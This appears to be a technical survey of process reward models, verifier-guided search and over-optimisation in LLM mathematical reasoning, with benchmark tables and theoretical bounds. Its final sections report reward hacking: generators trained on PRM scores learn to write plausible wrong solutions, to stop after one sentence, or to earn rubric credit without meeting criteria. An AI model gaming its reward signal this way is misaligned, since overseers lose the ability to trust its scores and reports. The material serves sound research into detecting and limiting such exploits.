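In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give their generative PRM the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and the steps that follow. In its critique, the PRM assesses whether the current step fits what came before, whether later steps use it properly, whether it is valid in itself and whether it still serves the original question. The researchers trained it first on a stronger model's analyses of solutions with deliberately inserted errors, then on hard examples from PRM800K.

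Without the later steps, the model found the first error in 49.2% of cases, chose the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. Given the later steps, it chose the wrong step in 15.7% of cases. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to exploratory steps that look wrong until later reasoning justifies them.

But an unfinished solution has no later steps, so a program must complete it before GPRM can judge the current step. Using later steps could also change what the score means, from whether a step is correct to whether it does lasting harm. In the egg solution, step 2 wrongly gives 3 × 12 as 38, but step 3 repairs the error.

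### Current accuracy

The table lists average F1 on ProcessBench for verifiers released since 2023.

| Verifier | Year | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B parameters | 2023 | 31.5% |
| Skywork-PRM, 7B | 2024 | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 2024 | 61.9% |
| o1-mini as a judge | 2024 | 87.9% |
| EurusPRM (implicit), 7B | 2025 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B and 72B | 2025 | 73.5% and 78.3% |
| GenPRM (generative), 7B | 2025 | 74.3% |
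| GPRM (generative), 4B and 14B | 2026 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

PRMs improved a great deal between 2024 and 2025 but much less since then, although GPRM matches older, larger models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result on ProcessBench in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. None of the PRMs in the table scores as high as o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024 and that was only prompted to look for errors. Current reasoning models would probably score higher still. Dedicated PRMs remain in use because they are small and need little compute. For example, *Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to find where a failed solution first goes wrong, then has a stronger model rewrite it from there.

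The averages cover problems of very different difficulty. On Omni-MATH, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model found the exact first error in 64.8% of faulty solutions and found no error in 78.8% of correct ones. Used as a veto, it would block about a fifth of correct solutions and more than 64.8% of faulty ones, because flagging the wrong step counts as a failure in the test but still blocks the solution. These solutions came from open models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may make subtler mistakes.

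Some of the remaining errors may come from different definitions of an error. The verifier in *LeanPRM* learned to flag any unjustified step, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Across three training checkpoints, the number of flags placed before the first error labelled in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference in labelling rules may explain most of the verifier's lower score, but does not test this.

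First errors are harder to find in agent trajectories. On Agent Error Bench, which covers simulated household tasks, online shopping and general assistance, GPRM with 14 billion parameters located the earliest error in 54.0% of cases. GPT-4.1 located it in 28.0% when prompted directly, and a specialised debugging method built on GPT-4.1 did so in 45.0%. GPRM had access to the steps after each error, so its result measures diagnosis after a failure, which is easier than catching the error before the agent's next action.

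## How does search use step scores, and why do small errors grow?

A program can use a PRM's step scores to choose which unfinished solutions the generator should continue. If the PRM detects a bad step early, the program can use its remaining computation on a better prefix. But the program makes this choice many times per problem, each time relying on scores for solutions that could still end up right or wrong.

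### Step-level beam search

The most common method is step-level beam search. Its two settings are N, the number of prefixes the program examines at each step, and the width w, the number it keeps.

1. Sample N first steps for the prompt.
2. Score each of the N prefixes with the verifier.
3. Keep the w highest-scoring prefixes and discard the rest.
4. Sample N/w next steps for each survivor, which gives N longer prefixes.
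5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the survivors are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

With N = 8 and w = 2, the program samples four continuations of each of the two prefixes it kept. Suppose the continuations of the first prefix score 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.41, and those of the second score 0.78, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.33. The program keeps the two continuations with the highest scores, which both come from the first prefix. It drops the second prefix, although the best continuation of that prefix scored only 0.02 less than one the program kept.

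Joo and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that best-of-N and greedy step selection are the extremes of this procedure. In best-of-N, w = N, so each prefix gets one continuation and the program discards nothing until the solutions are complete. In greedy step selection, w = 1, so the program samples N candidates for the next step and keeps only the best. The generator writes roughly the same amount of text either way, but the width determines how early the verifier's scores start to eliminate solutions.

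Other search methods use the same scores differently:

- **Tree search** stores the prefixes it sets aside and can return to them. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known version, also revises a prefix's score after exploring its continuations. Returning to old prefixes costs extra computation, because the generator has to write new text each time.
- **Step-level rejection sampling** builds one solution. It draws a next step, accepts it with a probability proportional to its score, and draws another if it rejects the first.
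- **Sequential Monte Carlo** keeps a population of prefixes, as beam search does, but chooses the survivors at random with probabilities that depend on their scores. A high-scoring prefix may survive in several copies, and a low-scoring one still has a chance.

### A discarded prefix does not come back

Best-of-N chooses once among complete solutions, whereas beam search chooses after every step, with less evidence. If the verifier wrongly keeps a bad prefix, it can correct the mistake after the next step, but beam search never returns to a good prefix that it has dropped.

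Call a prefix viable if the generator can still reach the right answer from it. Losing one viable prefix does little harm while another survives, but the search fails once it has discarded them all. If $\delta_t$ is the chance of that happening at step $t$, given that a viable prefix has survived until then, the chance of losing the search within $T$ steps is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\delta_t).$$

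If each of 20 steps has a 3% chance of discarding every viable prefix, the search fails $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or 46%, of the time. The failure rate falls to 18% if the chance per step is 1%, and rises to 95% if the chance stays at 3% but the search takes 100 steps.

Viability is less clear-cut in practice than in this formula. A language model can correct an earlier mistake, as in the egg solution, so almost every prefix has some chance of success. A generator that often corrects itself can still reach a right answer after the search loses the sound prefixes, so the formula overstates the damage.

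### Repeated sampling overtakes search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with sampling complete solutions on GSM8K and MATH. They used two open 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. The verifiers were a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data and a value model, which learns from final answers to estimate a prefix's probability of success. They sampled eight continuations of every surviving prefix and measured the coverage of the completed solutions.

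Search beat repeated sampling at first but fell behind as each method completed more solutions. On GSM8K, search with the PRM led by over 20 points at one solution, had lost its lead by 16, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows the lead of value-guided search over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points of coverage, by MATH difficulty level.

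| Complete solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

Search's advantage declined most on hard problems, where developers most want to use it. When Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems out of the training data, search's lead on those problems shrank to 1.2 points with one solution and became a 32.8-point deficit with 32 solutions.

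The comparison favors search by counting only complete solutions. Search examined eight candidates for each prefix it kept, so one guided solution required about as much text as eight ordinary ones. At equal computation, repeated sampling would overtake search sooner. But measuring coverage favors repeated sampling, because a user with 32 solutions still has to find the correct one.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs of the value model with N = 64 and w = 8. They sampled up to 16 completions of each prefix and counted the prefix as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the program had viable prefixes to choose from and discarded them all. In the rest, the generator had produced no viable prefixes. Considering more candidates at each step did not help and sometimes lowered coverage.

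They also tried choosing the eight survivors at random, with weights proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$. This raised the share of selections that kept a viable prefix by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. With T = 10, the choice was almost uniform, because scores between 0 and 1 can change the weights by only about 11%. Yet on MATH it kept a viable prefix 6.1 points more often than taking the top eight did. A plausible reason is that the top eight prefixes often resemble one another and share the same mistake. If a fifth of the candidates are viable, eight picked at random include a viable one at least 83% of the time. The experiment measured whether a viable prefix survived single steps, not final accuracy. A program that chose at random throughout would get no guidance from its verifier.

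### Why the highest score is often a lucky one

Joo and Klabjan explain these failures mathematically. They model a prefix's score as its true value, plus a systematic bias of limited size, plus Gaussian noise. The noise is independent between candidates and has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every candidate at a given step. A program that picks the highest score therefore selects partly for value and partly for favorable noise. The more bad candidates there are, the larger the highest noise value among them tends to be.

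Suppose one viable prefix is better than each of its rivals by two standard deviations of the noise in the scores, and the scores have no bias. A single rival outscores it 8% of the time. At least one of seven rivals does so 29% of the time, and at least one of 63 does so 62% of the time. If the program keeps the top eight of those 64 prefixes instead of only the first, the chance of losing the viable one falls from 62% to about a fifth.

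The general result is a lower bound for greedy step selection. Let $n_+$ and $n_-$ be the numbers of viable and non-viable candidates, and let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead, in value plus bias, that any viable candidate has over a non-viable one. Then for any number $a$,

$$P(\text{a non-viable prefix wins}) \ge \Phi(a)^{n_+}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(a + \frac{\Gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{n_-}\right],$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $a$. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate has noise above $a\sigma$. The second is the chance that some non-viable candidate has enough noise to overcome the lead as well. In the example with 63 rivals, the best choice of $a$ gives a bound of 39%, compared with the true figure of 62%.

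Search is riskier when viable prefixes are scarce, but examining more candidates is not necessarily harmful. If eight of the 64 candidates are viable, a non-viable prefix wins only 7% of the time, compared with 29% when one of eight is viable. A larger pool with the same proportion of viable prefixes therefore helps under independent Gaussian noise. The disappointing results that Yu and colleagues saw with larger pools suggest that similar prefixes share errors.

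Joo and Klabjan assume that noise shrinks as a solution gets longer, because the outcome becomes easier to foresee. In their theorem, the chance of at least one fatal selection still grows with depth, by the same multiplication that turned 3% into 46%.

### Keeping prefixes that differ

To handle shared errors, Joo and Klabjan propose maximin search. It keeps the beam procedure but changes which $w$ prefixes survive. Instead of the highest scores, it looks for the set $S$ that maximises

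$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j \in S} K_{ij}},$$

where $s_i$ is a prefix's score and $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of two prefixes in the verifier's internal representation, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the verifier's error varies smoothly with that representation, and $B$ limits its size, the subtracted term is exactly the largest total error the set could contain. The method therefore picks the set with the best worst case.

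Suppose two nearly identical prefixes score 0.90 and 0.88, an unrelated one scores 0.70, and $B$ is 0.5. The two similar prefixes total 1.78, and subtracting a penalty of $0.5 \times \sqrt{4} = 1$ leaves 0.78. The prefixes that score 0.90 and 0.70 total 1.60, and subtracting a penalty of $0.5 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.71$ leaves 0.89, so maximin search keeps this more varied pair.

Joo and Klabjan tested it with two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. Across four mathematics benchmarks and two budgets, ordinary beam search scored below best-of-N in 9 of 16 comparisons. Maximin search matched or exceeded best-of-N in all 16, with almost no extra running time. For one generator on MATH-500 with N = 64, accuracy was 65.8% for best-of-N, 66.4% for beam search and 70.2% for maximin search.

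The size of the overall gain is less clear. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement over beam search of 17% to 35%, but averages calculated from their results table are between 1 and 4 percentage points, or 3% to 28% in relative terms. The largest relative gains come from AIME, where each contest has only 30 problems and the models solved few of them. Joo and Klabjan also had no true step values for estimating $B$, so they set it from how much the scores varied within each solution. The worst-case guarantee doesn't strictly hold for that substitute.

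### Exact scores and slightly wrong ones

A program can also use step scores to sample from a chosen distribution instead of hunting for the top score. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study this use. Let $\tau(y)$ be the weight that the target gives to a complete output: $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ for the tilted distribution, or 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The value of a prefix is the average weight of the outputs that the generator would write from there:

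$$V(y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tau(y) \mid y_{1:h}\big].$$

For correctness, this is the success probability that some PRMs estimate. Step-level rejection sampling with the exact value picks each next step with probability

$$p(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{V(y_{1:h})}{V(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps cancels every intermediate value and leaves $p(y)\,\tau(y)$ divided by a constant, which is exactly the target distribution.

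An example from the paper shows how much less sampling this can require. A generator writes random strings of a, b and c, and the target is a random string without any c. A string of 20 letters avoids c with probability $(2/3)^{20}$, so on average, rejection sampling needs about 3,300 whole strings, while rejecting letter by letter needs about 30 letters in total.

Now suppose the verifier overrates every prefix that ends in a by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ and is otherwise exact. Each letter should be a with probability one half, but the sampler writes it with probability

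$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon}.$$

With an error of 10%, this is 52.4%. The difference is hard to see in one letter, but long strings contain too many a's. The table gives the total variation distance from the target, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of strings.

| Length of string | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
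| Distance from target | 2% | 6% | 19% | 55% | 98% |

The distance grows with the square root of the length until it nears its maximum. The sampler still never returns a string containing c, so in this example the error distorts the probabilities of acceptable outputs but doesn't produce unacceptable ones.

In a second example from the paper, guidance fails altogether. The verifier gives each prefix the correct value for the prefix one step shorter. The score then doesn't depend on the newest step, so all candidates for that step tie and the sampler writes what the generator would have written alone. The score reflects whether the previous step was good, but the sampler can no longer change that step.

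Errors need not grow if they are consistent, meaning the scores are the exact values for some slightly different target. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why implicit reward models, whose step scores come from one model's probabilities, sometimes guide decoding better than explicitly trained value models.

Even with exact values, beam search can still miss the best outputs when rewards can fall between 0 and 1. Suppose outputs are 20 random binary digits. Every output that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512. An output that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0 and no reward otherwise, so outputs that start with 0 average 1/1,024. Beam search with a width of up to 512 drops every prefix that starts with 0, so its final output has a reward of 1/512. Value-weighted sampling chooses 0 as the first digit a third of the time, and whenever it does, the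 final output has a reward of 1.

### Backtracking at random

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, which either adds a step to the current prefix or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a step is the generator's probability for that step times the score of the longer prefix. The weight for deleting is the score of the current prefix. VGB extends a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for a problem in theoretical computer science.

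In the three-letter example with a 10% error, VGB deletes the last letter 48.8% of the time when it is b and 51.2% of the time when it is a. It writes a too often, but it also deletes a more often, and the two effects cancel. If the scores of complete outputs are exact, then with enough moves the complete outputs VGB returns can match the target as closely as desired, even though the scores of partial outputs remain wrong. Without exact final scores, VGB can't converge to the target, but the error still doesn't grow with length.

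Sampling straight through takes a number of steps proportional to the output's length. The number of moves VGB needs to return a complete output grows with the cube of the length, or with the square in an improved version. For an output of 100 steps, the improved version needs roughly 10,000 moves instead of 100.

The guarantee also requires every score to be within a constant factor of the true value. A score of zero for a viable prefix violates this, however small the prefix's true value. Developers usually train value models to minimise average squared error, which doesn't rule out such mistakes. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where the scores are very close to the true values in absolute terms, but no efficient algorithm can find the good outputs.

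In experiments, VGB's advantage over step-level rejection sampling on the three-letter task increased with length when the verifier was a trained network. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's outputs had more accurate lengths, but the variety and types of test were about the same. To save time, the implementation stopped at the first complete output, which the theory doesn't cover. Even with this shortcut, VGB mostly needed more computation. None of the experiments involved mathematical reasoning.

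### Random selection followed by a vote

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines random selection with two scores and a vote. For each candidate step, a PRM estimates the probability $V$ that the step is correct, and a second model estimates the probability $Q$ that the solution will end correctly. The second score penalises steps that are correct but make no progress.

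The program accepts a candidate with probability $(VQ)^\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ makes it stricter. After five rejections, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher acceptance probabilities. It builds five solutions this way, each from scratch, so one misjudged step can't eliminate all of them. It then returns their most common answer.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 7-billion-parameter verifiers. The average covers MATH and four other benchmarks on Olympiad problems, science, common sense and logic puzzles. Compute is estimated in trillions of operations per problem.

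| Method | MATH | Average of five | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 70.6% | 47.9% | 2 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5% | 56.2% | 45 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by the verifier | 80.5% | 59.4% | 253 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4% | 46.0% | 339 |
| Beam search on success probability | 80.1% | 58.7% | 211 |
| Beam search on success probability, with a vote | 79.0% | 60.7% | 217 |
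| Sequential Monte Carlo | 78.7% | 57.5% | 288 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 10 | 81.1% | 63.1% | 290 |

Beam search guided by step-correctness scores was less accurate on average than generating a single answer, despite using about 160 times as much computation. It did improve accuracy on MATH, whose training problems supplied the verifier's training data. On science questions, it scored 44.8%, compared with 56.0% for a single answer. In a separate test on 100 problems per benchmark, larger budgets reduced its accuracy on science and Olympiad problems, but it remained competitive on MATH.

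The new method's lead comes more from how it selects steps than from combining two scores. With $\alpha = 10$, it averaged 61.8% using step correctness alone, 62.4% using success probability alone, and 63.1% using both. Beam search with a vote reached 57.0% using step correctness. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that the accepted steps follow the intended distribution if the scores are exact, but even with $\alpha = 1$ the program used its fallback, which only approximates that distribution, on about 46% of steps.

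### When guided search is worth its cost

Guided search is useful when the generator can usually find a good next step but seldom completes a whole solution. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, the generator gets each right 70% of the time, and it never recovers from a mistake. It then produces a correct solution about once in 1,250 attempts. With eight candidates at each step, a viable one is almost always available. Even if the verifier discards every viable prefix 3% of the time at each step, the search succeeds 54% of the time. The search generates about as much text as eight complete solutions, while repeated sampling would need almost a thousand solutions for the same chance of producing a correct one.

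If the generator instead gets each step right 97% of the time, a single attempt succeeds 54% of the time. The search still succeeds about 54% of the time, because the verifier's mistakes now limit it. Among eight independent attempts, at least one is correct 99.8% of the time, and a vote or a final check has a good chance of finding it.

The verifier's error rate matters as much as the generator's, and it rises outside the verifier's training domain. For a new kind of problem, it is therefore safer to start with a weighted vote over complete solutions. Before relying on search, developers can measure the risk by taking problems with known answers and completing both the prefixes the verifier would keep and those it would discard. If many completions of the discarded prefixes are correct and few completions of the kept ones are, a wider beam, random selection or no pruning will probably work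 better.

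## How do outputs come to exploit the verifier?

An output exploits a verifier when it gets a high score for something other than quality. Such outputs can reach the user in two ways. When a program selects among candidates, the generator stays the same, but a large batch turns up rare outputs that the verifier overrates. When a developer trains the generator on the verifier's scores, the generator learns to write such outputs. If the developer stops selecting, the overrated outputs become rare again, but a generator that has learned an exploit can produce it in a single draw with no verifier present. Researchers call both processes reward hacking or over-optimisation. In both, the verifier's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

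### Selection finds rare mistakes

Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but gets the verifier's top score. Best-of-N returns such a response whenever one appears among the N candidates, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$. This probability is 0.1% for one candidate, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

More candidates also improve the ordinary responses. Suppose the verifier ranks the other 999 in 1,000 perfectly. Let an ordinary response's quality be the share of ordinary responses it beats, and let the bad response have a quality of zero. The average quality of the returned response is then

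$$\frac{N}{N+1} \times 0.999^N.$$

| Candidates | Chance of returning the bad response | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Quality peaks at 31 candidates, even though the verifier misjudges only one response in 1,000. The verifier's score keeps rising as the developer draws more candidates, so it doesn't reveal the decline in quality. The best number of candidates also depends on how harmful the bad response is. If it did 100 times as much harm as the best response did good, the best number would be two.

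Khalaf and colleagues compare selection to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth, an effect economists call the winner's curse. This effect alone inflates the winning score but doesn't lower quality. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an average score of 3.5 and an average true quality of 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, these averages rise to 5.4 and 2.7. Quality falls only when the very highest scores go to worse outputs than slightly lower scores do.

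Best-of-N can end up below the fixed accuracy ceiling of a yes/no verifier because, as N grows, it selects outputs with scores closer to the top of the range, where the verifier may be least reliable.

### Where quality turns

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this decline systematically in 2022. They used one fixed reward model as the "gold" standard of quality, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised against those. Their main finding, as summarised in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), was that larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Later experiments often copy this design, which has the weakness that the gold model is also a learned verifier, so the experiments measure disagreement with another model, not with people.

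Khalaf and colleagues find that true quality can change in four ways as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When quality rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. Hacking is not inevitable for every verifier, because their theorem allows quality to rise throughout, despite the word "inevitability" in its title.

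They state the theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. For example, suppose a response is good if its score lies between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or in the top 0.001%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N returns a good response 10% of the time with one candidate, 91% with 100, 10% with 10,000 and almost always with a million. Average quality therefore rises, falls and rises again as N grows, which none of the four curves allows. For best-of-N, the result holds if quality, plotted against the score, changes direction at most once. That is a reasonable assumption for many verifiers, but a developer can't check it without labels for very high-scoring responses.

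The threshold has a simple interpretation. Let $u$ be the percentile of the returned output's score among the generator's outputs, and let $q(u)$ be the true quality at that percentile. For best-of-N, the condition that Khalaf and colleagues derive is equivalent to

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(q(u), \ln u\big) = 0.$$

Below the threshold, returned outputs with higher scores tend to be better. This tendency disappears at the threshold and reverses beyond it.

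Khalaf and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called HedgeTune, which estimates the best number of candidates, or the best temperature for soft best-of-N. They tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using an artificial verifier that was wrong only about its top-scoring responses. Even when it was wrong about only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with around 50 or more candidates. They also trained small reward models on a gold model's preferences, and in some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. When a reward model disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was not to select.

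HedgeTune needs true quality scores for a sample of responses. A developer might get them from a stronger judge that is too expensive to run on every request. The algorithm then picks one setting for the whole sample, which will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

### How much a rare error can cost

Huang and colleagues measure a reward model by its average squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, on the generator's ordinary outputs. A reward model can do well on this measure and still fail when used to select responses. If it overrates by one point a response that the generator produces once in 1,000 samples, and scores everything else correctly, $\varepsilon^2$ is only 0.001.

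Since best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the verifier's average error on the returned output to

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

In the example, this bound is 0.03 for one candidate, 0.32 for 100 and 1 for 1,000. The actual average errors are smaller, at 0.001, 0.095 and 0.63. But Huang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error does grow with N. For any large enough N, they can construct a generator and a reward model for which best-of-N falls short of a good policy by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

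Choosing N well limits the damage but does not remove it. A small N may miss the good responses, while a large N turns up responses that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Even at the best N, the worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 gives a loss of 0.01 rather than 0.001. These guarantees are for constructed cases, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may be a pessimistic description of real reward models.

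Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, limits how much selection can favour any one output. It gives an output the weight

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $r(y)$ is the verifier's score, $\beta$ sets the caution and $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the average weight equal to 1. The program estimates $\lambda$ from one batch of candidates and then uses rejection sampling on a second batch. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, whereas the tilted distribution's weight grows exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, no weight can exceed 11. The bad response would then appear at most 1.1% of the time under the target distribution, however many candidates the program drew.

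With a suitable $\beta$, this method matches the best possible worst-case loss up to a constant factor, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. When Huang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K with a reward model called OASST, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's did not decline. The developer still has to choose $\beta$, and the ideal value depends on the reward model's error, which is usually unknown.

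### A different measure of success

Block, who co-wrote that analysis, later argued that average quality is the wrong measure for many uses. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead uses win rate, which is how often the returned response beats a fresh draw from the generator. It also measures the reward model's error through pairwise comparisons, as how often the reward model misjudges which of two ordinary responses is better.

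They justify the change by how developers train and use reward models. When the only data are comparisons, a "true" numerical score may not exist. Best-of-N also depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them changes the squared error but not which output is selected.

By these measures, best-of-N is optimal if the developer chooses N well. Sriraman and Block show that Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method can be arbitrarily worse than their own alternative. They add that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the pessimistic method in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. The two theories are compatible because they assume and measure different things.

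In the newer analysis, reward hacking still occurs when N is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant with a penalty that applies only where selection makes an output more than $M$ times as likely as under the generator. They prove that, with a suitable penalty, this variant is also optimal and does not get worse as N grows.

Win rate suits a chat system that competes for users' preferences, but it doesn't measure how serious a failure is. The quality measure in the table above is almost exactly a win rate, and it peaks when the bad response appears 3.1% of the time, about 30 times as often as the generator writes it. That may be a good trade if the response is merely dull, but if it is dangerous, the developer needs a measure that counts the harm.

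### Caution about unfamiliar outputs

Limits on probability apply to all rare outputs, including good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead estimate how unfamiliar each response is to the reward model. They train a small network on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal representation of them. Its predictions are poor for responses unlike those in its training data, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each response's score and returns the response with the highest result. This reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, where a similar error is used to reward an agent for exploring unfamiliar situations.

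The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model. "Peak" is the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, and "final" is the accuracy with 512 candidates. Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K responses.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak and final | MATH-500, peak and final | BIG-Bench Hard, peak and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
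| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak and removed most of the decline. On the other two benchmarks, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar response, so much of the improvement there probably came from relying less on a poor verifier. The penalty's benefit on GSM8K also depended on predicting the reward model's representation. When the researchers used a random network as the target instead, the penalty never raised the peak and prevented much less of the decline.

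On a hard problem, the correct solution may be unusual, and a strong penalty on unfamiliar outputs would discard it. The method also assumes that exploits are rare. If a developer trains the network on samples from a generator that already exploits the verifier, the exploits will look familiar.

### Training makes the exploit common

Training on a verifier's scores repeatedly selects for high-scoring outputs and changes the generator each time. In a common version, the generator writes a group of outputs for each prompt, and the verifier scores them. The training algorithm then makes outputs with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. An overrated output that appears once therefore becomes more likely to appear again. If each round of training doubled the odds of the 1-in-1,000 response, the generator would write it about half the time after ten rounds.

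Tiwari and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM as the only reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's main result, a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines these two runs.

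The two PRMs failed in different ways because their scores measure different things. Skywork's model estimates the probability of success, and the generator learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions that looked promising. The Qwen model detects incorrect steps, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. The generator learned to write one introductory sentence and stop, since an output with no mathematics contains no incorrect steps.

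To measure how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained generator solve problems from AIME 2025, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived the rewording, but this does not show that reasoning improved, since training had hardly raised accuracy.

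The generator's accuracy on AIME was already low, so it could not fall much. The experiment shows that the PRMs' scores stopped tracking correctness, but it is weak evidence of how much ability a stronger generator would lose.

Simpler tests had not predicted these failures. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores from both the Qwen PRM and a larger Skywork model by less than 0.1 in most cases. Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for meaningless text that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. The search raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 but did not raise the Qwen model's. Yet training exploited the Qwen model faster and more completely, so a reward model's resistance to one kind of pressure is weak evidence that it will resist another.

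### Weak verifiers and incomplete criteria

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and have a language model mark which criteria a response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using these marks as the reward. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models checked the marks but took no part in training.

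Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

In total, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one. The difference appeared smaller before training, when the weak verifier wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones in the generator's responses, about two to four times the strong verifier's rates. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures count a credit as wrong if a majority of the three-member panel rejected it, while the later figures require all three members to reject it.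 Still, it suggests that error rates on ordinary outputs can understate how much a generator will exploit a verifier.

Both verifiers mistakenly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion (36% of mistakes overall), implied something without stating it (35%), or discussed the right topic without making the required claim (29%). These proportions were similar for both verifiers and hardly changed during training. The stronger verifier, which was of the same type, made fewer mistakes but still made all three kinds.

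The loss also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, so it was not just a disagreement between judges. The generator trained with the weak verifier peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training.

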